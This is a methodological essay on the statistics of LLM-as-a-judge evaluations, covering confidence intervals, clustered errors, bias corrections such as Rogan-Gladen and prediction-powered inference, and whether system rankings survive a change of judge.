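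Vennemeyer and colleagues report that inoculation prompting has the lowest share of successful attacks in both law and security. For the models trained on legal data, the share ranges from 11.8% to 12.3% across the six methods, each with an interval of about ±1.8 percentage points. These intervals don't establish that inoculation prompting is better than the other methods, or that the methods are equivalent. Because all the models faced attacks from the same benchmark, paired differences would have been a better test.

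An interval that includes zero doesn't prove equality either. A gap of 3 ± 3.5 is compatible with no difference and also with a difference of more than 6 points. To avoid ending up with such a result, one can work out the necessary number of questions in advance. Miller's formula, for an 80% chance of detecting a given gap, simplifies to:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the paired differences)² / gap²

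In the example, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 13.9. Detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 170 questions, a gap of 2 points about 380 and a gap of 1 point about 1,500.

### Questions that share a document

The standard error formula assumes that questions are independent. Legal datasets often contain several questions about one judgment, and security datasets often contain several about one threat report. A system that misreads a judgment may get every question about it wrong, so five questions about one judgment provide less information than five unrelated questions.

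Clustered standard errors allow for this by adding up how far the scores within each document deviate from the average together. If the documents are all the same size, the effect is roughly:

variance with clusters = ordinary variance × (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of questions per document, and r is the correlation between scores on questions about the same document. With 200 questions about 40 judgments, five for each, and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 2.2 times as large as it would be if the questions were independent. The interval grows from ±2.5 to ±3.7, and the 200 questions give the same precision as about 91 independent ones.

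The effect can be larger in practice. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three public tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. On RACE-H, which has only a few questions per passage, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger than the ordinary one.

The same correction applies to the paired differences between two systems' scores. Its effect may be smaller there because a difficult judgment lowers both systems' scores, and subtracting one score from the other cancels part of that drop.

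### Small sets and the bootstrap

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the central limit theorem to compute confidence intervals for sets of fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated right-or-wrong scores for systems whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, intervals that should contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller sets.

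They call this "a fairly catastrophic failure", which seems too strong for 100 questions, where making the intervals about a tenth wider would fix the problem. The criticism is justified for 20 questions. If a system answers all 20 correctly, s is zero and the formula gives 100% ± 0, which implies that the system can never make a mistake. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula that gives 84% to 100% here, or a simple Bayesian interval, which gives nearly the same range.

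Scores from 1 to 100 are less prone to this failure because they are rarely all the same, although a judge that gives almost every answer a 95 comes close. For small sets of such scores, 1.96 is also too small a multiplier, because s is only an estimate. With 20 questions, the multiplier from the t distribution is 2.09.

The bootstrap gives an interval without a formula. A program draws n questions at random from the n available, putting each one back before the next draw, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates their average score, repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, where it gives nearly the same result as the formula. It is more useful for quantities whose intervals have no simple formula, such as a median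 or a percentage improvement.

Bootstrapping is also unreliable on small evaluation sets. If all 20 answers in a set are correct, every resample contains 20 correct answers, so the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues found that both bootstrap and clustered intervals were too narrow on small sets. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) suggests adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data before resampling. In its simulations, this gave acceptable coverage at every sample size.

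A bootstrap also has to resample the data the way they were collected. When comparing two systems, it should draw questions and keep both systems' scores on each question together, since drawing the two sets of scores separately would lose the benefit of pairing. If questions share documents, it should draw whole documents with all their questions.

### Many comparisons at once

Six methods form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good, each pair would have a 5% chance of showing a difference at the 95% level, and the chance that at least one pair would show a difference is about 37%. It would be 54% if the pairs were independent, but each method appears in five of them. With five training budgets there are 75 comparisons, and chance alone would produce almost four differences on average.

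The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This widens the intervals:

| Number of comparisons | Multiplier | Gap in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 3 ± 1.9 |
| 15 | 2.94 | 3 ± 2.9 |
| 75 | 3.40 | 3 ± 3.4 |

A difference that looked clear on its own is barely significant after correcting for 15 comparisons and is not significant after correcting for 75. The correction is somewhat too strict when comparisons overlap. Choosing a few comparisons in advance is often better, such as each new method against supervised fine-tuning at the largest budget.

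Averaging each method over all budgets, as Vennemeyer and colleagues do in their summary table, also reduces the number of comparisons. But the scores at different budgets come from the same questions, so they shouldn't count as independent. With 200 questions and five budgets, the safe procedure is to average the five scores for each question and then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages rather than the 1,000 individual scores.

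### Correcting right-or-wrong verdicts

None of these adjustments removes judge bias. Removing it requires a human-graded sample, meaning answers that both the judge and experts have scored. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also give wrong results at known rates.

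The correction needs two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge accepts some answers rightly and others by mistake:

accepted share = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for accuracy gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

accuracy = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

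The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the values in Lee and colleagues' main example, and accepts 60% of a system's answers. The corrected accuracy is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%, so the judge's score was 10 points too high. For a system that is right 90% of the time, the same judge would accept 84% of answers, which is too low. This judge overrates systems with a true accuracy below 75% and underrates those above it, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct the error.

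The interval has to include the uncertainty about the judge as well as about the questions. Lee and colleagues' variance formula, leaving out small-sample adjustments, is:

variance = (P + W + C) / J²

- P = accepted share × (1 − accepted share) / number of answers that only the judge scored
- W = (1 − accuracy)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of wrong answers in the human-graded sample
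- C = accuracy² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of correct answers in the human-graded sample

With 1,000 answers that only the judge scored and a human-graded sample of 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, the variance is (0.00024 + 0.000525 + 0.000225) / 0.36 = 0.00275. The corrected accuracy is therefore 50% ± 10 points. The naive interval, 60% ± 3 points, is narrower but does not contain the true value.

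More judge verdicts would barely narrow the interval. Even with an unlimited number, it would be about ±9 points, because the uncertainty comes mostly from the human-graded sample. Uncertainty about specificity contributes the most, so it would be better for the experts to grade more wrong answers and fewer correct ones. Lee and colleagues propose first grading about ten answers of each kind, then dividing the remaining effort according to the judge's errors.

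In their simulations with this judge, naive 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of that accuracy where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. When GPT-4.1-mini judged six chatbots in Chatbot Arena, 95% to 99% of the corrected intervals contained the win rate among human voters.

In the worked example, the judge isn't needed once experts have graded 200 answers. If those answers were chosen at random, the expert grades alone would give an interval of ±7 points, which is narrower than the corrected one. According to Lee and colleagues' condition, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity has to reach at least about 0.85 on both before the corrected estimate can be more precise than expert grades alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but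 on AlpacaEval, which is easier for judges, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

Dividing by J makes the estimate very unstable for poor judges. In Fiedler's data, Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 when it judged one small model's answers to biology questions, and the Rogan-Gladen interval for that model covered most of the range from 0% to 100%.

### Correcting scores from 1 to 100

Sensitivity and specificity don't exist for a score of 72. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, works for any kind of score:

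corrected average = judge's average on all answers + average of (expert's score − judge's score) on the graded answers

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 of a system's answers an average score of 74. Experts grade another 100 answers, and their scores average 8 points lower than the judge's scores for the same answers. The corrected average is 74 − 8 = 66. The 100 answers have to be a random sample. If the experts grade only answers that looked suspicious, the 8-point difference will apply to suspicious answers and not to the other 1,000.

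The variance has one part for the judge's scores and one for the gaps between expert and judge:

variance = (standard deviation of judge's scores)² / 1,000 + (standard deviation of gaps)² / 100

The average gap doesn't appear in this formula because the correction removes it. A judge that is always exactly 8 points too high is therefore as useful as a perfect one. The judge becomes less useful as the gaps vary more from answer to answer, and if they vary more than the expert's scores do, using the judge makes the estimate worse than using the expert's scores alone.

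A refined version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight:

corrected average = expert's average + weight × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the graded ones)

With a weight of 1 this is the original method, and with a weight of 0 it ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the two sets of scores are related. The table compares the methods when the judge's and expert's scores both have a standard deviation of 18:

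| Method | Gaps with a standard deviation of 12 | Gaps with a standard deviation of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 expert grades only | ±3.5 | ±3.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.6 | ±4.1 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±2.4 | ±3.3 |

The judge's uncorrected average of 74 would have an interval of only ±1.1.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare these methods with the Rogan-Gladen estimator for right-or-wrong verdicts. They prove that with large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for every imperfect judge that does better than chance. PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance that any method can reach without further assumptions.

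They also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, of which the methods could use a tenth. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate had these average widths:

| Method | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

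An interval with a width of 0.76 or more is useless for a win rate, which can only lie between 0 and 1. The PPI++ intervals are a smaller improvement than they seem, because the ordinary formula gives a width of about 0.25 from the 41 to 49 human votes alone. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were apparently too inaccurate on these comparisons to narrow the intervals further.

Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan-Gladen because it remains accurate when the human-graded sample and the test set have different shares of correct answers, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that case, which can easily happen if a team reuses an old sample. When the human-graded sample is a fresh random sample of the answers under test, Chen and colleagues' recommendation is better.

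For scores on a scale, Chen and colleagues suggest improving the correction further by estimating which expert score corresponds to each judge score, rather than applying one correction to all answers. A judge's 90 might correspond to an expert's 85, but its 70 to an expert's 45. In their simulations, the intervals from all the corrected methods contained the true value about as often as they should, and the methods that let the correction vary with the judge's score gave the narrowest intervals.

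### How many expert grades a judge can replace

Dorner and colleagues worked out the most that any such correction can save. For right-or-wrong scores, even with unlimited judge verdicts, a sample of expert grades becomes worth at most:

number of expert grades / (1 − correlation²)

The correlation is the one between the judge's and the experts' scores for the system under test. The same limit applies to PPI++ with scores on a scale. Agreement figures from legal studies give an idea of the possible savings:

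| Result | Correlation | 100 expert grades are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| LeMAJ, relevance of contract answers | 0.35 | 114 |
| LeMAJ, correctness of contract answers | 0.70 | 196 |
| BenGER, German exam solutions | 0.76 | 237 |
| GPT-5 on American law exams, best case | 0.93 | 740 |

These values are probably too optimistic for a single system, because its answers usually vary less in quality than those from a mixture of good and bad systems.

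Dorner and colleagues' main result applies when a judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the system it scores is right. The squared correlation then can't exceed 0.5, so the correction can at best halve the number of expert grades needed.

Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 answers right and the judge makes 20 mistakes. If the judge rejects all 20 wrong answers but also 20 correct ones, half of its rejections are wrong. The squared correlation between its grades and the experts' is still 0.375, and 100 expert grades combined with the judge's give the same precision as 160 expert grades alone. If the judge instead accepts 10 wrong answers and rejects 10 correct ones, they give the precision of only 116, although the judge agrees with the experts just as often.

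In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with right-or-wrong verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. In the earlier applications they reviewed, the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

The bound doesn't apply if judging is much easier than answering, and a good reference answer can make it easier. In the fine-tuning study, the judge is also larger than the eight-billion-parameter Llama model it mainly scores. Using the judge there could therefore, in principle, reduce the number of expert grades needed by more than half. But if the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.3 with lawyers' grades, adding them to 100 expert grades would give no more precision than 110 expert grades alone.

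*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' ratings on a scale and found that the scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in the ratings. Prediction-powered inference gave accurate averages, but it was typically no more precise than the human ratings alone, and its intervals were wider. Recalibrating the judges' scores removed nearly all of their average error, but so did replacing every score with a single constant estimated from the workers' ratings alone.

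All these corrections also treat the experts' grades as the truth. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that many rating tasks have more than one defensible answer, which makes prediction-powered inference questionable too. They had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge chosen in the usual way performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by their method, which allows for several reasonable ratings.

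Correcting a judge's scores for legal answers with the grades of the strictest marker in the Munich experiment would produce a very different average from using the most lenient marker's grades, and both confidence intervals could be narrow. At least two lawyers should therefore grade the sample, and the reported result should include how much their grades differed.

For the fine-tuning study, one lawyer spending ten minutes per answer would need about 100 hours to grade 100 answers from each of the six methods at a single training budget. Grading only one method's answers and applying the same correction to all six would take much less time, but Fiedler found that this can make the worse system look better, with a confidence interval that excludes zero.

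## Whether rankings survive a change of judge

Correcting a judge's scores requires expert grades, which most teams that compare systems don't have. They usually rely on the ranking instead, hoping that another judge would put the systems in the same order even if it scored them differently.

### Why poor scores can give a good ranking

Suppose system B's answers are always 5 points better than system A's, and the judge's error on each answer is random, with a standard deviation of 15 points. On a single question, the judge scores B's answer higher only about 59% of the time. Over 200 questions the errors largely average out, so B's average score is almost certain to be higher.

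Now suppose the judge also likes A's style and adds 2 undeserved points to each of its answers. The table shows how often B comes out ahead:

| B's true lead | Questions | Random errors only | Random errors plus 2 points for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 200 | over 99% | 98% |
| 1 point | 200 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 point | 2,000 | 98% | 2% |

The bias does little harm when the lead is 5 points, but it reverses the order when the lead is only 1 point. In that case, asking more questions makes the wrong order more certain.

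Resampling the questions is a weak test of a ranking if the judge stays the same. In *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score exam answers in law and nine other subjects from 0 to 3. They report that the ranking of models barely changed when they drew new questions. But GPT-4o was the judge every time, so any bias it had toward one model's style would have carried over to each new set of questions.

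A judge that treats every system alike can still rank them in the wrong order. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that treating systems alike is enough to recover their ranking when only two scores are possible, but not when there are three or more. For example, if wrong answers deserve 0, partly right ones 50 and right ones 100, then system A, whose answers are all partly right, deserves an average of 50. System B, which is right 60% of the time and wrong otherwise, deserves 60. If the judge scores right and wrong answers correctly but gives every partly right answer 100, A gets 100 and B gets 60, so A ranks first when B should. This could easily happen with long legal answers, because most of them are partly right.

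### The case for trusting rankings

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of how well judges rank systems. Ten language models scored answers by 63 systems to 500 demanding chatbot prompts, each using four scoring methods. Eight reward models, trained specifically to rate answers, scored them too. The study compared the rankings from these 48 setups with one based on human votes in Chatbot Arena.

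Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings as the share of system pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The best setup reached 0.83, so it ordered roughly nine out of ten pairs as the voters did. Asking a language model for a number from 0 to 100, much as the fine-tuning study does, worked well, averaging 0.75. Comparing each answer with one from a fixed older model averaged 0.71.

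Judges that did better on single answers were not always better at ranking systems. Gera and colleagues explain that ranking depends on how a judge's errors are spread over the systems, as well as how many it makes. A judge that is right about nearly every answer can still rank a system too high if its few errors mostly favor that system.

Most of the judges shared some of these errors. Many overrated Athene-70B, a fine-tuned Llama model, so much that they ranked it first. An older version of GPT-4 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Swapping one judge for another would often have left both errors in place. The study used general prompts, and Gera and colleagues draw no conclusions about specialised fields.

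*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 18 systems. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with Chatbot Arena's. Llama-3.1-70B reached only 0.69 when scoring answers one at a time, but 0.93 when comparing them in pairs. Weaker judges often gave nearly identical scores, so averaging them barely separated the systems. The fine-tuning study also averages scores that an open-weight judge gives to one answer at a time, although that judge is newer and has a reference answer.

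Counting which system wins each question, instead of averaging the scores, may help. On one set of prompts, this raised Llama's correlation from 0.56 to 0.88. But on another set it lowered the correlation for Mixtral, an older open-weight model, from 0.67 to 0.27, so it isn't a safe default.

The high correlations also depend on having systems of very different ability. Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pairs of systems with close Chatbot Arena ratings, excluding pairs that voters couldn't clearly separate. Almost every judge did much worse. On one set of prompts, GPT-4o's agreement with the voters fell by 25 points out of 100 when the ratings differed by about 40 points or less. A 40-point lead in the ratings means winning about 56% of the votes.

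They say that an important case of closely matched systems is versions fine-tuned from the same base model, and the six methods in the fine-tuning study fit that description exactly. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint in *The Progress Illusion*, that researchers establish a judge's reliability under conditions quite unlike those in which developers use it.

### Three judges on 81 German cases

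*GPBam* is the most detailed test so far of whether judges agree on a ranking of long legal answers. Its 81 public-law cases come from a course at the University of Passau that prepares students for the state examination. Thirty-two models each attempted a complete legal opinion on every case. Of the 2,592 attempts, 21 were empty, cut off or failed.

Three open-weight judges from different developers graded each essay: GPT-oss-120b from OpenAI, Qwen3.6-35B from Alibaba and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each judge received the case, the reference solution and the essay, and had to match the essay to the solution section by section, explain its assessment, and then give a score from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. The essay's score is the median of the three scores, multiplied by 100, and a model's score is the average of its essay scores over the 81 cases.

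The judges also graded three control answers per case. The reference solution scored 100 every time, while the solution to a different case and an answer that only repeated the facts both scored 0. This is some evidence that the judges don't reward style alone, because the solution to the other case was expert legal writing full of citations.

But a judge with the reference solution in its prompt can recognise a copy of it, or an essay about another case, without any legal knowledge. The controls anchor the ends of the scale, but they don't show whether an essay scored 60 is twice as good as one scored 30. They didn't include the answers that are hard to grade, such as a plausible essay with one serious mistake or a sound solution that took a different approach from the reference.

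The scores ranged from 4.81 to 76.42, and the judges often disagreed about how high they should be:

| Model | GPT-oss-120b | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.1 | 90.5 | 74.3 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 62.4 | 79.0 | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.5 | 53.8 | 37.8 | 43.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.3 | 39.5 | 26.6 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 4.8 |

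The lowest and highest judges' scores for Claude Opus 5 were 20.4 points apart. A reader who saw only the Qwen judge's score would think Claude had nearly mastered the exam.

The judges agreed much better on rankings. The Spearman correlation between any two judges was between 0.95 and 0.99 across the 32 models, and between 0.78 and 0.81 across individual essays. The Qwen and DeepSeek judges ranked the models almost identically (0.99), but their quadratic weighted kappa was the lowest of the three pairs (0.82) because the Qwen judge usually gave higher scores.

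All three judges were also among the 32 models. To estimate how much each judge favoured itself and other models from its developer, *GPBam* compares the judge's scores for those models' essays with the other two judges' scores for the same essays. Removing this excess lowered the scores of DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 2.72 points, Qwen3.6-35B by 2.35 and GPT-oss-120b by 1.60. The scores of other models from the judges' developers changed by at most 0.62 points.

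The correction left the order of the models unchanged but cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's lead over Qwen3.5-397B, the next model in the table, from 2.29 points to 0.19. A lead of about 2 points in this benchmark could therefore come almost entirely from self-preference. The method can't detect a preference that all three judges share, because it measures each judge against the other two.

No legal expert has graded any of the essays. Instead, Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model than the three judges, graded 21 essays written by models from three levels of ability. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the panel's. The two agreed closely about poor essays, but for every 10-point rise in the panel's score, Claude's rose by only about 5.6. Claude's comments suggest that the panel was too lenient about invented provisions and reversed outcomes, the same errors that GPT-4o missed or excused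 in the Polish exam.

Some evidence for the ranking doesn't depend on a judge. In a separate task, the models had to recite 100 provisions from memory, and ordinary software compared the results with the official text. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the essay scores. Such a close match suggests that the ranking is connected to legal ability, although a general index of model capability also reached 0.85.

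The correlation with length, 0.71, is more worrying. The judges are instructed to score a short answer that skips the detailed application of the law markedly lower than a long one that attempts it. Longer essays may well be more complete, but if this instruction leads to undeserved points for length, all three judges probably award them, and their agreement with each other stays high.

### Five judges against human votes

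Han and Kim compared judges' choices with people's, using 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which a user had chosen between two chatbots' answers. Five models judged the same pairs of answers in both orders, without a reference answer. If a model's choice changed with the order, the result counted as a tie. The comparisons covered nine chatbots, and 33 pairs of chatbots had enough votes.

The study was preregistered, meaning that Han and Kim fixed their predictions and analysis before collecting the main results. They predicted that judges would often disagree with individual votes but still rank the systems well, with a median Kendall's tau above 0.8. The first half was right and the second was wrong:

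| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall's tau | Spearman correlation | Clear winners that match the voters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 7 of 14 |

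The median tau was 0.67. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means that a judge reversed two pairs, 0.67 means six and 0.17 means fifteen. The last column covers the 23 pairs with a clear winner in the votes. GPT-6 Luna named a clear winner for 14 of these pairs and was right on about half of them, which is no better than chance.

Luna's errors were systematic. Compared with the voters, it strongly favoured Anthropic's systems, which occupy the last three places in the human ranking. More verdicts would not have corrected these errors. For 16 of the 23 pairs, even the largest samples tested (up to 100 verdicts) did not reliably recover the voters' choice. With Haiku or Flash-Lite as the judge, 25 verdicts were enough for 22 of the 23 pairs.

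A team without human votes might accept a result only if a judge from another provider confirms it. Han and Kim found that this raised accuracy, but only because it filtered out Luna's mistakes. When Luna and a second judge agreed, they were right about seven of eight pairs, and the other 15 pairs were left without a result. When Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed, they were right about 22 of 23 pairs, the same as either judge alone, because both had made the same mistake. The team can't tell from agreement alone whether the check has filtered out mistakes or both judges have made the same one.

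The study has some weaknesses. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor result. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge for practical reasons after seeing part of the results. And each comparison has only one vote. In comparisons where all three of the cheaper judges picked a winner, all three contradicted the vote 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements with the vote had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. Either shared bias among the judges or careless votes could explain the difference.

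### Why the two studies differ

The choice of statistic explains a small part of the difference. *GPBam* reports Spearman correlations for its rankings, which are usually higher than Kendall's tau. Han and Kim's median rises from 0.67 to 0.78 when it is also measured with Spearman.

The range of ability matters more. The models in *GPBam* run from a small Llama model that could barely attempt the exam to one that scored 76, and almost any sensible judge would put those two in the right order. The published scores make it possible to check what happens in a narrower range. Nine models, from Mistral Large down to Gemma-4-31B, have final scores within 5 points of each other. Among these nine, the judges' rankings match much less well:

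| Judges | All 32 models | Nine models within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| GPT-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.6-35B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, ranks fourth of the nine when GPT-oss-120b is the judge and last with the other two judges. The correlations are rough because there are only nine models and some may be equally good. But they come from the same judges, essays and prompts as the high correlations for the full table, so the narrower range alone is enough to lower them. *GPBam* treats only the top two models as clearly distinct from each other and from the remaining thirty.

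Luna did no better than chance on Han and Kim's 23 pairs with a clear human winner, even though the winner took at least 60% of the votes in each pair. Narrow gaps therefore don't fully explain their results.

The reference solution is probably another reason for the high agreement in *GPBam*. It gives all three judges the same list of issues to look for, while a judge in Chatbot Arena has no such list. Sharing a list should make the judges more accurate if the solution is sound, but it would also make them agree on the wrong scores if the solution were outdated.

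The tasks also differ, because a German exam case has a largely settled solution, whereas chatbot users may disagree about whether a friendly answer is better than a brief one. Rankings seem to be least stable where taste matters most. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, reports that rank correlations between judges and human panels were typically 0.35 or less and that changing the judge often reordered the models. Human rankings can also be fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* found that removing a very small share of the votes can change the order of the top systems in Chatbot Arena, so a judge that disagrees with such a ranking isn't necessarily wrong.

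*GPBam* measures whether judges agree with each other, while Han and Kim measure whether judges agree with people. Because judges can share mistakes, studies with human graders, such as the Colombian benchmark, provide better evidence on rankings in law, although that benchmark's 15 models also differed widely in ability.

The fine-tuning study has reference answers, as *GPBam* does, but its six methods are probably closely matched, which is when a second judge is most likely to rank them differently. Checking this would be cheap, since Han and Kim spent about $157 on judging. If judges from two other developers rescored the same answers and disagreed about which method came first, readers would know not to rely on that part of the ranking. Even if they agreed, a lawyer and a security expert would still have to grade some of the answers, because the judges might share the same mistake.

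## When a shared judge's errors cancel in a comparison

Vennemeyer and colleagues expect any bias in their judge to affect all six fine-tuning methods similarly. If it does, subtracting one method's average score from another's removes the bias. This works when the judge scores every answer too harshly. But if the judge gives long answers higher scores than they deserve, it can rank the wrong method first when the methods produce answers of different lengths.

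### What cancels and what remains

A simple model splits a judge's score into four parts:

score = a + b × quality + c × feature + noise

Quality is the score a large panel of experts would settle on. The feature is anything else the judge responds to, such as length, bullet points or resemblance to the reference answer. The constant a is the judge's general severity, b is how many points its score rises when quality rises by one point, and c is how many undeserved points it adds per unit of the feature. A perfect judge has a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0.

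Subtracting system B's average score from system A's gives:

judged gap = b × true gap + c × difference in the feature

The severity a is the same for both systems, so it cancels. The noise averages out over many questions. If b is between 0 and 1, it shrinks the gap between the systems without changing their order. The last term disappears only if the judge ignores the feature or both systems have the same amount of it.

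Suppose A is truly 2 points better than B and b is 0.6. B's answers are 150 words longer on average, and the judge adds 1.5 points per 100 words:

judged gap = 0.6 × 2 − 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05

B comes out ahead. A would need a true lead of more than 3.75 points (2.25 / 0.6) to come first. Asking more questions only makes the wrong result look more certain. With a standard deviation of 13.9 for the paired differences, as in the earlier example, the intervals would be:

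| Questions | Judged lead of A |
|---|---|
| 200 | −1.05 ± 1.9 |
| 1,000 | −1.05 ± 0.9 |
| 5,000 | −1.05 ± 0.4 |

With 200 questions, a careful reader would call the comparison undecided. With 1,000, the same reader would conclude that B is better.

In this example, b also matters, even though it can't reverse the order by itself. If b were 1, the length bias would leave the two systems almost tied, at −0.25. A judge that is poor at recognising quality gives the true gap less weight, so any bias affects the result more.

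Psychologists call the underlying requirement measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in every group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes it as a necessary condition for comparing test scores between groups. For a judge, this means equally good answers from different systems should get the same score on average. The paper also describes a weaker form, in which the test responds equally strongly to the trait in both groups but its baseline can differ between them. That isn't enough to compare averages. If a judge has the same b for two systems but gives one of them 3 extra points, the measured gap between their averages is still wrong by 3 points.

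b and c are hard to estimate from judges' scores alone. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) models the verdicts of several judges in a similar way, with a separate slope, offset and noise level for each judge. The paper uses the correct labels only to evaluate the method, so quality in the model is whatever preference the judges share. If every judge favored long answers, the model would count length as quality.

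Judges seem to be better at ignoring irrelevant changes than at noticing relevant ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a judge must keep its verdict when an edit preserves the substance and change it when a small edit alters the substance. Where judges scored at least 0.90 on the first test, their overall score was 0.945 on that test but only 0.319 on the second. In the formula, a small c therefore does not guarantee a large b.

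Agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge is reliable either, because a judge could match many human votes by responding to surface features that people also like. In the same study, simple models that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-bench.

### How a ceiling reverses the order

The formula assumes that b is the same for poor and excellent answers. A judge that rarely gives high scores violates this assumption, and the ranking can then reverse even when the compared answers don't differ in length or style.

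Suppose half of system A's answers deserve a 40 and half deserve an 80, while all of system B's answers deserve a 58. A's true average is 60, so A is 2 points better. If the judge never gives more than 70, A's average falls to (40 + 70) / 2 = 55. B's average is still 58, so B now leads by 3 points. The judge applies the same ceiling to both systems, but it lowers only A's average because only A has answers that deserve more than 70.

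This could happen in a study of fine-tuning if one method produces both excellent and poor answers and another produces consistently mediocre ones. A floor causes the opposite problem by hiding how bad the worst answers are. Plotting each system's scores would reveal a pile-up at either end that the average alone would hide.

### The errors of one judge across twelve systems

Published figures allow an estimate of b for a model closely related to the fine-tuning study's judge. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models answer questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Each model then judged all the answers, deciding whether each answer met each criterion. There were no human verdicts on these answers, so the researchers used the majority vote of five strong judges as the reference.

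With its average error subtracted, Qwen 3 30B, one of the twelve judges, still scored the small Gemma 3 4B 4.9 points too high and GPT-5 6.4 points too low. A straight line fitted to its errors for all twelve systems gives a b of about 0.66, so this judge shrinks the gaps between systems by roughly a third. After correcting for that shrinkage, errors of −1.5 to +2.6 points remain for individual systems.

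These errors rarely change the order. Twelve systems form 66 pairs, and Qwen 3 30B reverses only three of them. In all three, the panel's scores for the two systems differ by 2.3 points or less:

| Pair | Panel's gap | Qwen 3 30B's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 3 4B | 2.3 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3 4B | 2.1 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 30B | 0.1 | −0.2 |

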